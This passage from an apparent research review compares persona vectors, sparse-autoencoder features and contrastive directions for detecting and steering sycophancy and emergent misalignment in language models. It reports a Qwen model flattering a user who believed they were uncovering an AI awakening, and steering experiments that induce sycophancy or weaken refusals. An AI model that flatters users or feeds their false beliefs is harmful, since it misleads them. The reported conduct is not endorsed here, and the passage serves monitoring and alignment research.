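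Heyman and Vandeputte looked at what such an instruction does inside Llama-3.2-3B. They took replies written under a prompt for sycophancy, ran them through the model again without the prompt, and compared the activations token by token. The prompt had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere, so it is a poor imitation of the instruction. They trained a replacement in which the strength depends on the activation:

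$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\, z$$

This unit has the same form as a single SAE feature, with $w$ as the encoder vector and $z$ as the decoder vector, but it was trained to imitate a prompt rather than to help rebuild activations. The best versions steered better than fixed vectors, especially when the replies had to stay coherent, and compared favourably with prompting on persona traits.

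### Fine-tuning along the vector

A persona vector can also measure whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character. The developer runs the same prompts before and after training, and measures how far the average activation has moved along the vector:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar x_{\text{after}} - \bar x_{\text{before}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

As *The Assistant Axis* notes, Chen's group showed that persona vectors can detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. This is a narrow form of model diffing, because each vector measures one trait chosen in advance, whereas OpenAI's comparison covered two million features. Using a persona vector takes less work, but it would not have revealed that sarcasm features contribute to emergent misalignment unless somebody had already built a vector for sarcasm.

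The same measurement can help screen data before training. If the answers in a dataset lie much further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them will probably push the model in that direction. The screen's accuracy depends on the vector, and a vector that contains a lot of warmth would also flag data that is merely polite.

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which the developer adds the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning the model on sycophantic data and removes it afterwards. Adding the vector reduces how much the weights must change to fit the data. Suppose the model starts with a reading of 1 along the vector, and fitting the training answers requires a reading of 5. Without steering, training changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If steering adds the missing 4 units, the weights don't need to change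 in that respect, and the model returns to about 1 when the developer removes the vector. If steering adds only 3 units, the weights have to provide the fourth, and some sycophancy remains.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They used Chen's pipeline unmodified, fine-tuned three open models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, and steered at coefficients from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning without steering raised the expression of these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the effect of steering at a coefficient of 3 on sycophancy and on two measures of how often the model complied with unsafe requests.

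| Model | Sycophancy at 3 | HarmBench, from 0 to 3 | XSTest, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Preventative steering clearly reduced sycophancy in Llama, but the larger Qwen model remained very sycophantic. Steering did little harm to general ability, with MMLU accuracy varying by no more than 2.1 percentage points as the coefficient changed. This agrees with Chen and Arditi, who had earlier recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores.

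The two safety tests gave conflicting results on refusals in every model. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, while compliance on XSTest rose by 17 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The group also had to guess the layer for the larger Qwen model by scaling up from the smaller one, which may explain part of its weak result.

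The hallucination vector changed refusals far more, and it affected refusal more than hallucination. On HarmBench, the smaller Qwen model's compliance fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, but its hallucination score was still 77.3%. Training on the hallucination data had weakened refusals, and the steering may have prevented that damage.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at inference time, while the models wrote their replies. This brought the traits below 6% in every model, and replies stayed coherent except in one hallucination test. Because they used the original models, which had not been trained to flatter, the results don't show that subtraction would repair a model that had been, even though they look much better than those from preventative steering.

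### Which features make up a vector?

A persona vector and an SAE feature direction are both vectors in the residual stream, so breaking a sycophancy vector down into SAE features could show whether it is mostly flattery, agreement or an enthusiastic tone. Simply feeding the vector to the SAE to see which features activate can be misleading.

SAE features can't have negative values, but a persona vector is a difference, and parts of it may be negative. Suppose sycophantic replies have more of a praise feature than honest ones, and less of a feature for correcting mistakes, and that the two feature directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular:

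$$v = 3\,d_1 - 2\,d_2$$

The encoder's ReLU sets the negative match with the correction feature to zero, so the SAE's description of $v$ would include only praise, even though steering with $v$ also suppresses corrections. The encoder's biases also distort the description, because training fitted them to complete activations rather than to differences between two averages.

The cosine similarity between $v$ and each feature direction avoids the problem with signs. In this example, it is about 0.83 for the praise feature and −0.55 for the correction feature. These values don't show which component causes the vector's effect, because the smaller one may affect later layers more strongly. To find out, a researcher would have to steer with each feature separately or remove one component at a time from the vector.

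*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) discusses earlier work on other traits, in which researchers passed steering vectors for GPT-2 XL through an SAE. Only some of the resulting features were relevant to the behaviour. Removing the features that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved the steering, which suggests that contrastive vectors carry unwanted material and that an SAE can help remove it.

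Researchers can also start with features and measure how they move the model along a contrastive direction. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports this for the difference between replying as the assistant and playing a role. In the assistant's replies, all but two of the features had an average activation share below 1%, compared with about 19% in role-play and 76% in stories. Steering with them moved the model along the contrastive direction and visibly changed its persona. Story-telling features therefore seem to account for part of the difference between a role and the assistant. Steering with Sonnet's praise feature and measuring movement along a persona vector for sycophancy would show whether the two are related.

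### The assistant axis

The contrast between the assistant and other roles can be turned into a direction of its own. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, whose steering results came up earlier, call it the assistant axis. They had a language model list 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and had three open models answer 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. A judge kept the replies in which the model really played the part. The axis is the model's average activation as the default assistant minus the average over all the roles:

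$$a = \bar x_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar x_r$$

Averaging over so many roles should cancel most of what is specific to any one of them. The group also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without labeling which role was the assistant. At the middle layer, that direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis in all three models, and the default assistant lay close to one end of it. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much each one resembles the assistant.

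Two reasonable definitions of "the assistant" give similar but not identical directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.83 (an angle of about 34 degrees) between the published axis and a vector made with Chen's pipeline, with five roles from the far end of the axis as the contrast.

Lu's group used the axis to keep models in character. In their method, activation capping, the experimenter sets a minimum $\tau$ for the reading along the axis. With $a$ scaled to length 1,

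$$x' = x - a\,\min(a \cdot x - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the reading is 2, the formula adds 3 units along the axis. If the reading is 7, it adds nothing. Unlike clamping, capping intervenes only where the model has moved too far from the assistant. Capping eight layers of Qwen 3 32B or sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

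The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. Qwen became highly sycophantic in one of the conversations where it drifted. The user came to believe they were uncovering an AI's awakening and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it responded more cautiously and did not encourage the belief.

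This is a single conversation, but it fits the evidence from the previous sections that a stronger assistant persona need not flatter more. That doesn't make the axis a measure of sycophancy, because a model that calls a weak essay brilliant may be behaving as it does by default, and capping would then leave the flattery unchanged. When the group steered base models towards the assistant end, the models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful, so the axis includes some of the agreeableness that might encourage flattery.

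When the axis is used as a monitor, it also matters whether it is read on the model's words or the user's. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a small experiment on the same Qwen conversation, with capping applied only while the model wrote. The readings on the model's words stayed near the assistant end, as intended. The readings on the user's words were largely independent of the persona the model had adopted, so they may describe the user rather than the model.

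### A skeptic against a targeted vector

Lu's group published its role vectors, and Kelkar and colleagues used them to test whether a vector against sycophancy has to come from data about sycophancy. They compared the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge with a CAA vector made from about 2,000 labelled pairs, and with ten random vectors. The questions were the philosophical ones described earlier, each shown with its answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. Besides the share of sycophantic answers, the researchers measured the model's preference for them:

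$$s = \log p(\text{user's answer}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

A drop of 1 in $s$ makes the user's answer about 2.7 times less likely relative to the other answer. They used half the questions to choose the steering strength and tested on the rest, repeating this for several random splits. In each split, 12% to 15% of the test questions had also been used to choose the strength in another split, so the two sets were mostly but not completely separate.

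| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, change in $s$ | Gemma 2 27B, points | Qwen 3 32B, change in $s$ | Qwen 3 32B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's change in $s$ in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The Gemma result is convincing because every role lay at least 2.5 standard deviations beyond the average random vector. In Qwen, the random vectors varied so much that the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. CAA did no better in Qwen. It steers with the opposite sign, and random vectors applied that way lowered $s$ by 1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The 98% figure therefore compares the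 roles with a vector that barely stands out from noise on this measure. CAA, the Skeptic and the Devil's Advocate look more effective when measured by the share of sycophantic answers. The Judge does not, because it made Qwen less sure of the user's answer without often changing its choice.

The role vectors differed from the CAA direction, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value at the steered layer. Kelkar's group points out that perpendicular directions could still feed the same computation in later layers, so low similarity doesn't prove that the vectors act through different mechanisms. Similar vectors could also have different effects. In Gemma, the Judge was closer to the Peacekeeper, with a cosine of 0.65, than to either of the other critical roles, yet the Peacekeeper hardly changed $s$.

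Kelkar and colleagues left the assistant axis out of their main comparison because it combines many roles, but they report its effect in an appendix. Steering with it lowered $s$ by 0.38 in Gemma and by 2.41 in Qwen, more than any other vector reported for Qwen. Lu defines the axis so that its positive direction points towards the assistant. If Kelkar and colleagues kept that sign, moving Qwen closer to its default persona made it less sycophantic, which would be further evidence against the idea that the assistant persona causes sycophancy.

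A vector that reduces agreement might also make a model reject true statements. To test this, the group gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims, and an AI reviewer checked whether each reply stated the correct fact. When steered with the Skeptic, Judge or CAA vector, Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 replies, as it did without steering. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it did so in 13 replies, and the other three were unclear.

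This result is reassuring about knowledge but is weaker evidence of justified agreement. The reviewer credited a reply if the fact appeared in it, whether or not the model explicitly agreed with the user, and some credited replies contained other errors. Most of the saved replies were cut off at 500 characters. The random vector in this test was ten times as strong as the roles and produced only repetitive nonsense, so it was not a useful control. The group did not measure general ability, praise or free replies on a large scale, and did not compare the roles with a persona vector for sycophancy.

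### Tone, length and agreement

CAA's paired answers rule out differences in length and wording at the point where researchers record the activations, but the answers may still differ in more than sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) gives preliminary results for four small Llama and Qwen models. A CAA vector for sycophancy was most similar to a vector for extraversion and had little or no similarity to vectors for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Part of the sycophancy vector may therefore represent a lively, sociable tone, which would fit the enthusiasm of the reply about desserts. The vectors might also be similar because the examples of extraversion were agreeable.

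Reply length is a bigger confound for persona vectors, because they are computed from whole replies. Averaging over tokens stops a long reply from counting for more than a short one, but the model may still represent how long or detailed a reply is. One remedy is to compute a unit vector $u$ from long and short replies that are equally honest, then remove it from the sycophancy vector with the formula Sun's group used to remove addressee directions.

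In the worked example from the first section, the sycophancy vector was $(2, 1, 0)$ and its second coordinate tracked length. Removing the length direction $u = (0, 1, 0)$ leaves $(2, 0, 0)$. If flattery itself tends to make replies longer, this step would also remove some of the flattery. Choosing replies of equal length would be safer.

Steering with a role vector also makes the model talk like the role. Qwen already corrected a false claim about water without steering, and under the Skeptic vector it opened the correction with "I must respectfully disagree". Only a change in the answer itself shows that steering has reduced deference, and a comparison with random vectors of the same size shows how much of that change any vector would cause.

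Sycophancy is hardest to separate from general agreement, because a sycophantic reply usually agrees with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* describes a way to tell them apart, in which the user states an opinion in one conversation and the opposite opinion in another. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it also tended to disagree with the opposite claim, so it probably had a stable preference. On seven other topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%.

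Subtracting the average activation for agreement from the average for disagreement gave a direction that made the model agree less. At the strongest setting that kept replies coherent, agreement on those topics fell to 9%. Replies did not become systematically shorter, so the vector was not simply making the model say less. As before, agreement with true statements also fell, by about a fifth to 72%. Testing only false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with them even without the vector.

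Llama represented sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts in largely different subspaces. The steering direction overlapped equally with both because it came from examples of every kind of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that a direction built by comparing the two kinds can do better. They also built directions from realistic conversations in which a user keeps pressing a point. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement had 13 times as much effect on how soon the model gave in as the direction for genuine agreement.

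## Direct comparisons of features with contrastive directions

Most experiments on sycophancy use either SAE features or contrastive directions, so they don't show which method works better. A few groups have compared the two on the same tasks. Features did better when the researchers had only one or two examples of a concept. With dozens of examples, contrastive directions steered somewhat better, until other researchers improved the way they chose features. Only one of these comparisons reports numbers for sycophancy. There, a contrastive direction beat a set of features, and combining the two beat either alone.

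Which method is better also depends on the purpose, since a direction that is excellent for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. A developer who wants a less flattering model cares about how much steering changes the behaviour and what else it damages. Someone monitoring a model's replies needs to detect flattery reliably. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model needs a method that can find unexpected problems.

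### One or two examples per concept

Templeton and colleagues made an early comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of seven features that had steered the model successfully, they collected one or two texts containing the feature's concept and similar texts without it. They then built a contrastive direction from the activations at the last token of these texts and tried to steer with it.

For gender bias and agreement, the contrastive directions worked about as well as the features. They failed for sycophancy, secrecy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers also could not tell what any of the directions represented from the texts that activated them most strongly.

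The method worked for agreement but failed for sycophancy, which is interesting given the evidence that praise and agreement have separate directions. But the group printed none of the replies, and the difference may be due to better example texts for agreement.

So few examples are a serious handicap for the contrastive method. Suppose the two texts in a pair differ by an amount $s$ along the trait's direction, and by an amount $r$ in unrelated ways, such as subject and wording. If the unrelated differences point in a new random direction for each pair, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks them to about $r/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine similarity between the contrastive direction and the trait's true direction is then

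$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/(n s^2)}}$$

If the unrelated differences in each pair are five times as large as the trait, the cosine between the contrastive direction and the trait is about 0.20 with one pair and 0.27 with two. It rises to 0.82 with 50 pairs and 0.99 with 1,000. At a cosine of 0.20, adding one unit of the trait also adds about five units of the unrelated differences, so the model may produce nonsense before it shows the trait. Using more pairs doesn't remove a difference that occurs in all of them, such as the flattering replies being longer.

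An SAE feature doesn't have this problem because the SAE has already learned its direction from a large body of text, so we only need the examples to choose which feature to use. Sonnet's smallest SAE has 1,048,576 features, so 20 yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick one. To find a contrastive direction, we have to estimate every coordinate of the vector from the examples.

The design of the comparison also favoured features. The researchers included only concepts for which feature steering had worked, and usually reused the texts that had led them to the feature. A fair test would also include concepts for which the SAE had no good feature. Templeton's group acknowledges that contrastive directions may do as well or better with more examples. It expects features to be useful mainly for revealing directions that nobody would have thought to specify.

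### A test with 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave the contrastive method many more examples. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses served as examples without it.

In the steering test, Gemma had to follow an instruction while also bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

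$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. A reply rated 0 on any of the three scores 0 overall, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets no credit. The researchers chose a steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions, then tested it on the other half.

In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. The table shows averages over both models and all layers tested, with detection measured by AUC.

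| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

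Contrastive directions steered better than SAE features, but both did much worse than prompting. In the larger model, the contrastive direction scored 0.322 and the SAE feature 0.191 at layer 20, but the gap was smaller at layer 31, where they scored 0.158 and 0.140. Peng and colleagues point out that prompting has a natural advantage here, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and including a topic is an easy instruction.

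Methods that detected well did not necessarily steer well, so a feature that reliably detects flattery may still be a poor way to reduce it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than an SAE feature. Choosing SAE features using labelled examples, rather than the features' own labels, closed about 90% of the detection gap between features and contrastive directions but did not improve steering.

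The test depends heavily on the SAE features' machine-written labels. Wu's group took its 500 concepts from these labels, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote examples to match them. If a label was wrong, the contrastive direction was trained on the concept in the label, while the SAE feature represented something else and scored badly. The group acknowledges that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

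The contrastive directions were also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. The directions may therefore partly represent differences between the two models' writing styles. These differences could also make the concept easier to detect. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, and the researchers note that it exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text. Counting words would help less with sycophantic agreement, which depends on whether the user's claim is true.

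Peng and colleagues describe another large detection study, which avoids the problem of choosing a single feature. In it, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as telling whether a tweet is happy, using either Gemma-2-9B's activations or all the SAE features computed from them. The SAE features did not give better results, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the SAE losing information when it rebuilds the activations, which leaves less in its features for a classifier to use.

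### Choosing a feature by its effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu's group had chosen the wrong features. They distinguished input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. A label based on the texts that activate an input feature may describe it accurately even if the feature is useless for steering.

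A feature in layer 8 of one Gemma model responds to the word "primary". When the researchers strengthened it moderately, it had no clear effect on a sentence about a woman in the distance, but when they strengthened it further, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", although this isn't apparent from the texts that activate it most. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

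To find output features, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction would promote most if the model read it as a final activation. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature. The output score is the change this causes in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the rank of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens among all the candidates for the next token, $p$ is its probability, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If "hair" goes from almost no chance to being the most likely next token with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. Few features had high scores for both input and output.

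The researchers then repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated test without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, repeated test with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Contrastive directions, original test | 0.322 | 0.158 |
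| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With selection, SAE features scored higher than the contrastive directions had in the original test and came closer to LoRA. But at layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the test without any selection. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this. They did not repeat the test for the contrastive directions, which might also have scored higher the second time. The scores with selection also leave out every concept whose feature did not meet the threshold, whereas the contrastive directions were scored on all 500 concepts.

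Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, independently support the distinction between input and output features. They used only the model's weights to compare feature directions with its vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features tended to detect input words and late features tended to predict output words. They also switched off features that seemed to promote particular words. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the expected word's score more than switching off a feature of matched size from the same layer.

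A feature with a low output score can still have an effect. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can redirect the model's attention without promoting any recognisable word, and Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in the middle layers. The features for praise in Sonnet and the toxic persona in GPT-4o both come from middle layers. A model can flatter a poem, a business plan or a user's intelligence in quite different words, so selecting features by a score based on 20 tokens might exclude a good praise feature. OpenAI strengthened each candidate feature and graded whole replies, which suits personas better.

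In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* revisited the test with better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. They kept up to 50 matches per forum, then clamped each of these features and scored the replies as Wu's group had done.

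On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original test, but below prompting. The result held at a layer the researchers had not used while developing the method. Removing the threshold on Arad's output score made only a modest difference. These results suggest that inaccurate labels caused part of the original problem, and that activating texts can identify useful features if the labels are accurate.

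The new test was also easier. Prompting scores rose too, probably because the model understood the simpler labels better. The researchers kept only the features that best matched their tags, and they did not build new contrastive directions for these topics. SAE features have caught up with the published scores for contrastive directions, but no test in this series compared the two methods on the same improved concepts.

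### Cleaning up a sycophancy vector

None of these tests on Gemma measured sycophancy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, did, and they combined the two methods as well as comparing them. Their method, SAE-RSV, starts with a contrastive direction and uses SAE features to remove irrelevant material and add what is missing. For sycophancy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it works as follows:

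1. Build a contrastive direction $v$ from 50 pairs of multiple-choice answers, as in CAA.
2. Find the SAE features that are more active on the sycophantic answers than on the others. There were 108.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini read each feature's label and decide whether it is relevant to sycophancy. It kept 8 and rejected 100.
4. Combine the directions of the rejected features, weighted by activation, into a noise vector $v_{\text{noise}}$.
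5. Search the rest of the SAE for features whose labels resemble those of the relevant features, have a language model check them, and average their directions into $v_{\text{useful}}$. The researchers added 12 features this way.
6. Steer with the combined vector:

$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

Suppose $v = (2, 1, 0)$, where the first coordinate represents flattery, the second punctuation, and the third another form of flattery that the 50 pairs did not include. If $v_{\text{noise}} = (0, 1, 0)$, $v_{\text{useful}} = (0, 0, 1)$ and all three strengths are 1, the refined vector is $(2, 0, 1)$.

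The researchers steered the model towards sycophancy on 50 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged how often it succeeded:

| Method | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|
| No steering | 2% |
| SAE features chosen by activation differences | 4% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 10% |
| Contrastive direction | 20% |
| Contrastive direction with noise removed | 24% |
| Contrastive direction with useful features added | 30% |
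| Contrastive direction with both changes (SAE-RSV) | 34% |

This is the closest to a like-for-like test on sycophancy, and the contrastive direction outperformed SAE features by 20% to 4%. The poor result for the features may be due more to how the researchers chose them than to the features themselves. They used an existing method that selects features by how much their activation differs between the two kinds of answer, and this method often picks features that respond to punctuation and common words. They did not test features chosen by their effect on replies, or a prompt asking for sycophancy. The "no steering" condition used only an instruction to be helpful.

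Adding missing features helped more than removing noise, perhaps because 50 multiple-choice questions cover only some kinds of sycophancy. The researchers report that SAE-RSV with 10 pairs did as well on sycophancy as a contrastive direction built from 1,000, which would make it useful when examples are hard to collect.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. The difference between 20% and 34% is seven replies out of 50. SAE-RSV beat the contrastive direction on all four other behaviours tested, including hallucination, but it has more settings to adjust, and the researchers tuned them separately for each behaviour. For corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), they published results for 25 combinations of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. Their main result of 98% is the highest of these, and the median is 90%. The plain contrastive direction scored 86%. If they chose the settings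 using the same questions as the final score, the real advantage is smaller.

The test also does not separate praise from agreement. The original pairs were about agreeing with users, but the search for similar labels could have added features for compliments, so some of the improvement may be in praise. Unsteered Llama was sycophantic in only one of 50 replies, so the experiment shows how well each method can cause sycophancy but provides little evidence of how well each can reduce it.

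### Two directions for emergent misalignment

Contrastive directions can also control emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who built a contrastive direction for each of several models that had become misaligned after training on different narrow datasets. Their main finding was that the directions were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one such direction from the activations at every layer of a misaligned model reduced its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%.

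OpenAI's results with the toxic persona feature were less uniform, since subtracting it reduced misalignment much more in some misaligned versions of GPT-4o than in others. The two results are hard to compare because the models, training data and interventions all differ. OpenAI subtracted a fixed amount of one feature at one layer, whereas Soligo's group removed the direction it had found at every layer, so later layers could not restore it.

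The similarity of the contrastive directions is compatible with OpenAI's finding that different training data strengthens different features. Suppose one model's direction is $(2, 1, 0)$ and another's is $(2, 0, 1)$, where the coordinates represent a toxic persona, sarcasm and understatement, in that order. Their cosine similarity is $4/5 = 0.8$, even though each contains a feature that the other lacks. Soligo and colleagues caution that the success of one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

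OpenAI's method needed a trained SAE but no labelled examples of misaligned replies, which a contrastive direction requires in place of an SAE. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned replies to build a direction for each model and layer. The paper warns that these directions may also capture differences in content or style, so it doesn't treat them as a direct measure of misalignment.

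This makes the feature more useful as an early warning, because its activation rose in GPT-4o before the model gave any misaligned replies on the main test. A developer could not yet have built a contrastive direction from the model's own misaligned replies. The developer could perhaps have used a direction from another copy of the model with more harmful training, since directions from different datasets are so similar.

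Researchers could compare the two directly in an open model with a published SAE, such as Llama-3.1-8B. They could train the model on harmful medical advice, then remove either its strongest misaligned persona feature or a contrastive direction, using the same layer and operation for both. The cosine similarity of the two directions would show whether they are largely the same.

### Side effects

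Stronger steering usually impairs a model more, whichever method supplies the direction. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Gemma followed instructions steadily less well as steering strength increased, under every method. When they steered earlier layers, even the target concept became less evident beyond a certain strength. They note that the loss of ability agrees with a 2024 evaluation by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, who steered with features related to social bias. Arad and colleagues cite the same evaluation as evidence that a feature's effects don't always match the texts that activate it.

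Researchers have since measured side effects, but their results are hard to compare. Sun's group found almost no loss of chat quality when steering with a feature, and Panickssery's group found some loss of knowledge when steering with a contrastive direction. The two groups used different models, tests and steering strengths, so their results don't show that features are safer.

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured one side effect of both methods on the same model. They calculated the entropy of short word sequences in the replies, which falls when a model repeats itself. For sycophancy, the entropy was 7.96 both without steering and with the contrastive direction, 7.83 with SAE features and 7.81 with SAE-RSV. None of these methods made the model noticeably repetitive, whereas fine-tuning lowered the entropy to 6.88. Entropy does not measure whether a model gives wrong facts or rejects a user's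 correct claims.

A fair comparison would adjust each method until it reduced sycophancy by the same amount before measuring the damage. Suppose a feature lowers false agreement from 50% to 40% and a knowledge test score by one point, while a contrastive direction lowers false agreement to 20% and the score by three points. The feature does less damage, but it also reduces sycophancy less, and at a strength that lowered false agreement to 20%, it might lower the score by five points. Wu's group addressed this problem by plotting the presence of the concept against instruction following at many strengths, but they did so for general concepts, not sycophancy.

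The way researchers apply a feature can also cause damage. The procedure Arad and colleagues describe doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the model loses information in addition to having one feature changed. Jørgensen and Hansen add the error back, but still call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

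Features have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement about SAEs. The tests in which SAEs did badly involve detecting a known concept or steering towards it. One example they give is making a model more sycophantic. The more successful applications start with a question, such as which qualities of a headline predict clicks, and use the SAE's features as a list of possible answers.

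Templeton and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such a list. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, first looked for directions that represented whether a square held a black or a white piece. The model instead represented whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. A contrastive direction between black and white squares would have mixed these two cases, because black is the current player on some turns and the opponent on others.

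An auditor also might not have thought to look for the sarcasm features in GPT-4o. Templeton's group makes a similar point about the inner-conflict feature in Sonnet.

A contrastive method can also detect an unexpected change. A developer could subtract a model's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards, without naming any trait. But the result would be a single vector combining everything that changed, which the developer would still have to interpret. SAE features can help with that if the SAE has features for the relevant changes.

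Research on sycophancy could therefore use SAE features to find what else changes when a model becomes more flattering, then use contrastive directions to measure or reduce the traits that matter. Peng and colleagues caution that this division of labor may not last, since SAEs have been improving on tasks with known concepts.

### The methods side by side

The changes from 2% in the table all come from the experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues, so they can be compared with one another. The other results come from different tests. The last column shows whether any work covered here compares the method with its SAE or contrastive counterpart on sycophancy.

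| Method | Data needed | Sycophancy result | Known weakness | Like-for-like test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's praise feature | Trained SAE, one or two texts | Extravagant praise on one prompt | Label may not match the feature's ordinary role | Yes, but without scores and with very few examples |
| SAE features chosen by activation differences | Trained SAE, 50 pairs | 2% → 4% | Often selects irrelevant features | Yes |
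| Contrastive direction (CAA) | 50 pairs | 2% → 20% | Includes any consistent difference between the examples | Yes |
| SAE-RSV | Trained SAE with labels, 50 pairs | 2% → 34% | Depends on labels and on several tuned settings | Yes |
| Persona vector | Description of the trait | Below 6% in three models when subtracted | May include tone and length | None |
| Negative context feature in tuned Gemma | Trained SAE, texts with and without the cue | AITA validation 0.50 → 0.41 | May represent conversational style | None |
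| Toxic persona feature | Trained SAE, 44 prompts, model before and after training | Not measured | Does not account for factual errors | None |
| Contrastive direction for misalignment | Aligned and misaligned replies, such as 50 pairs | Not measured | May include content and style | None |
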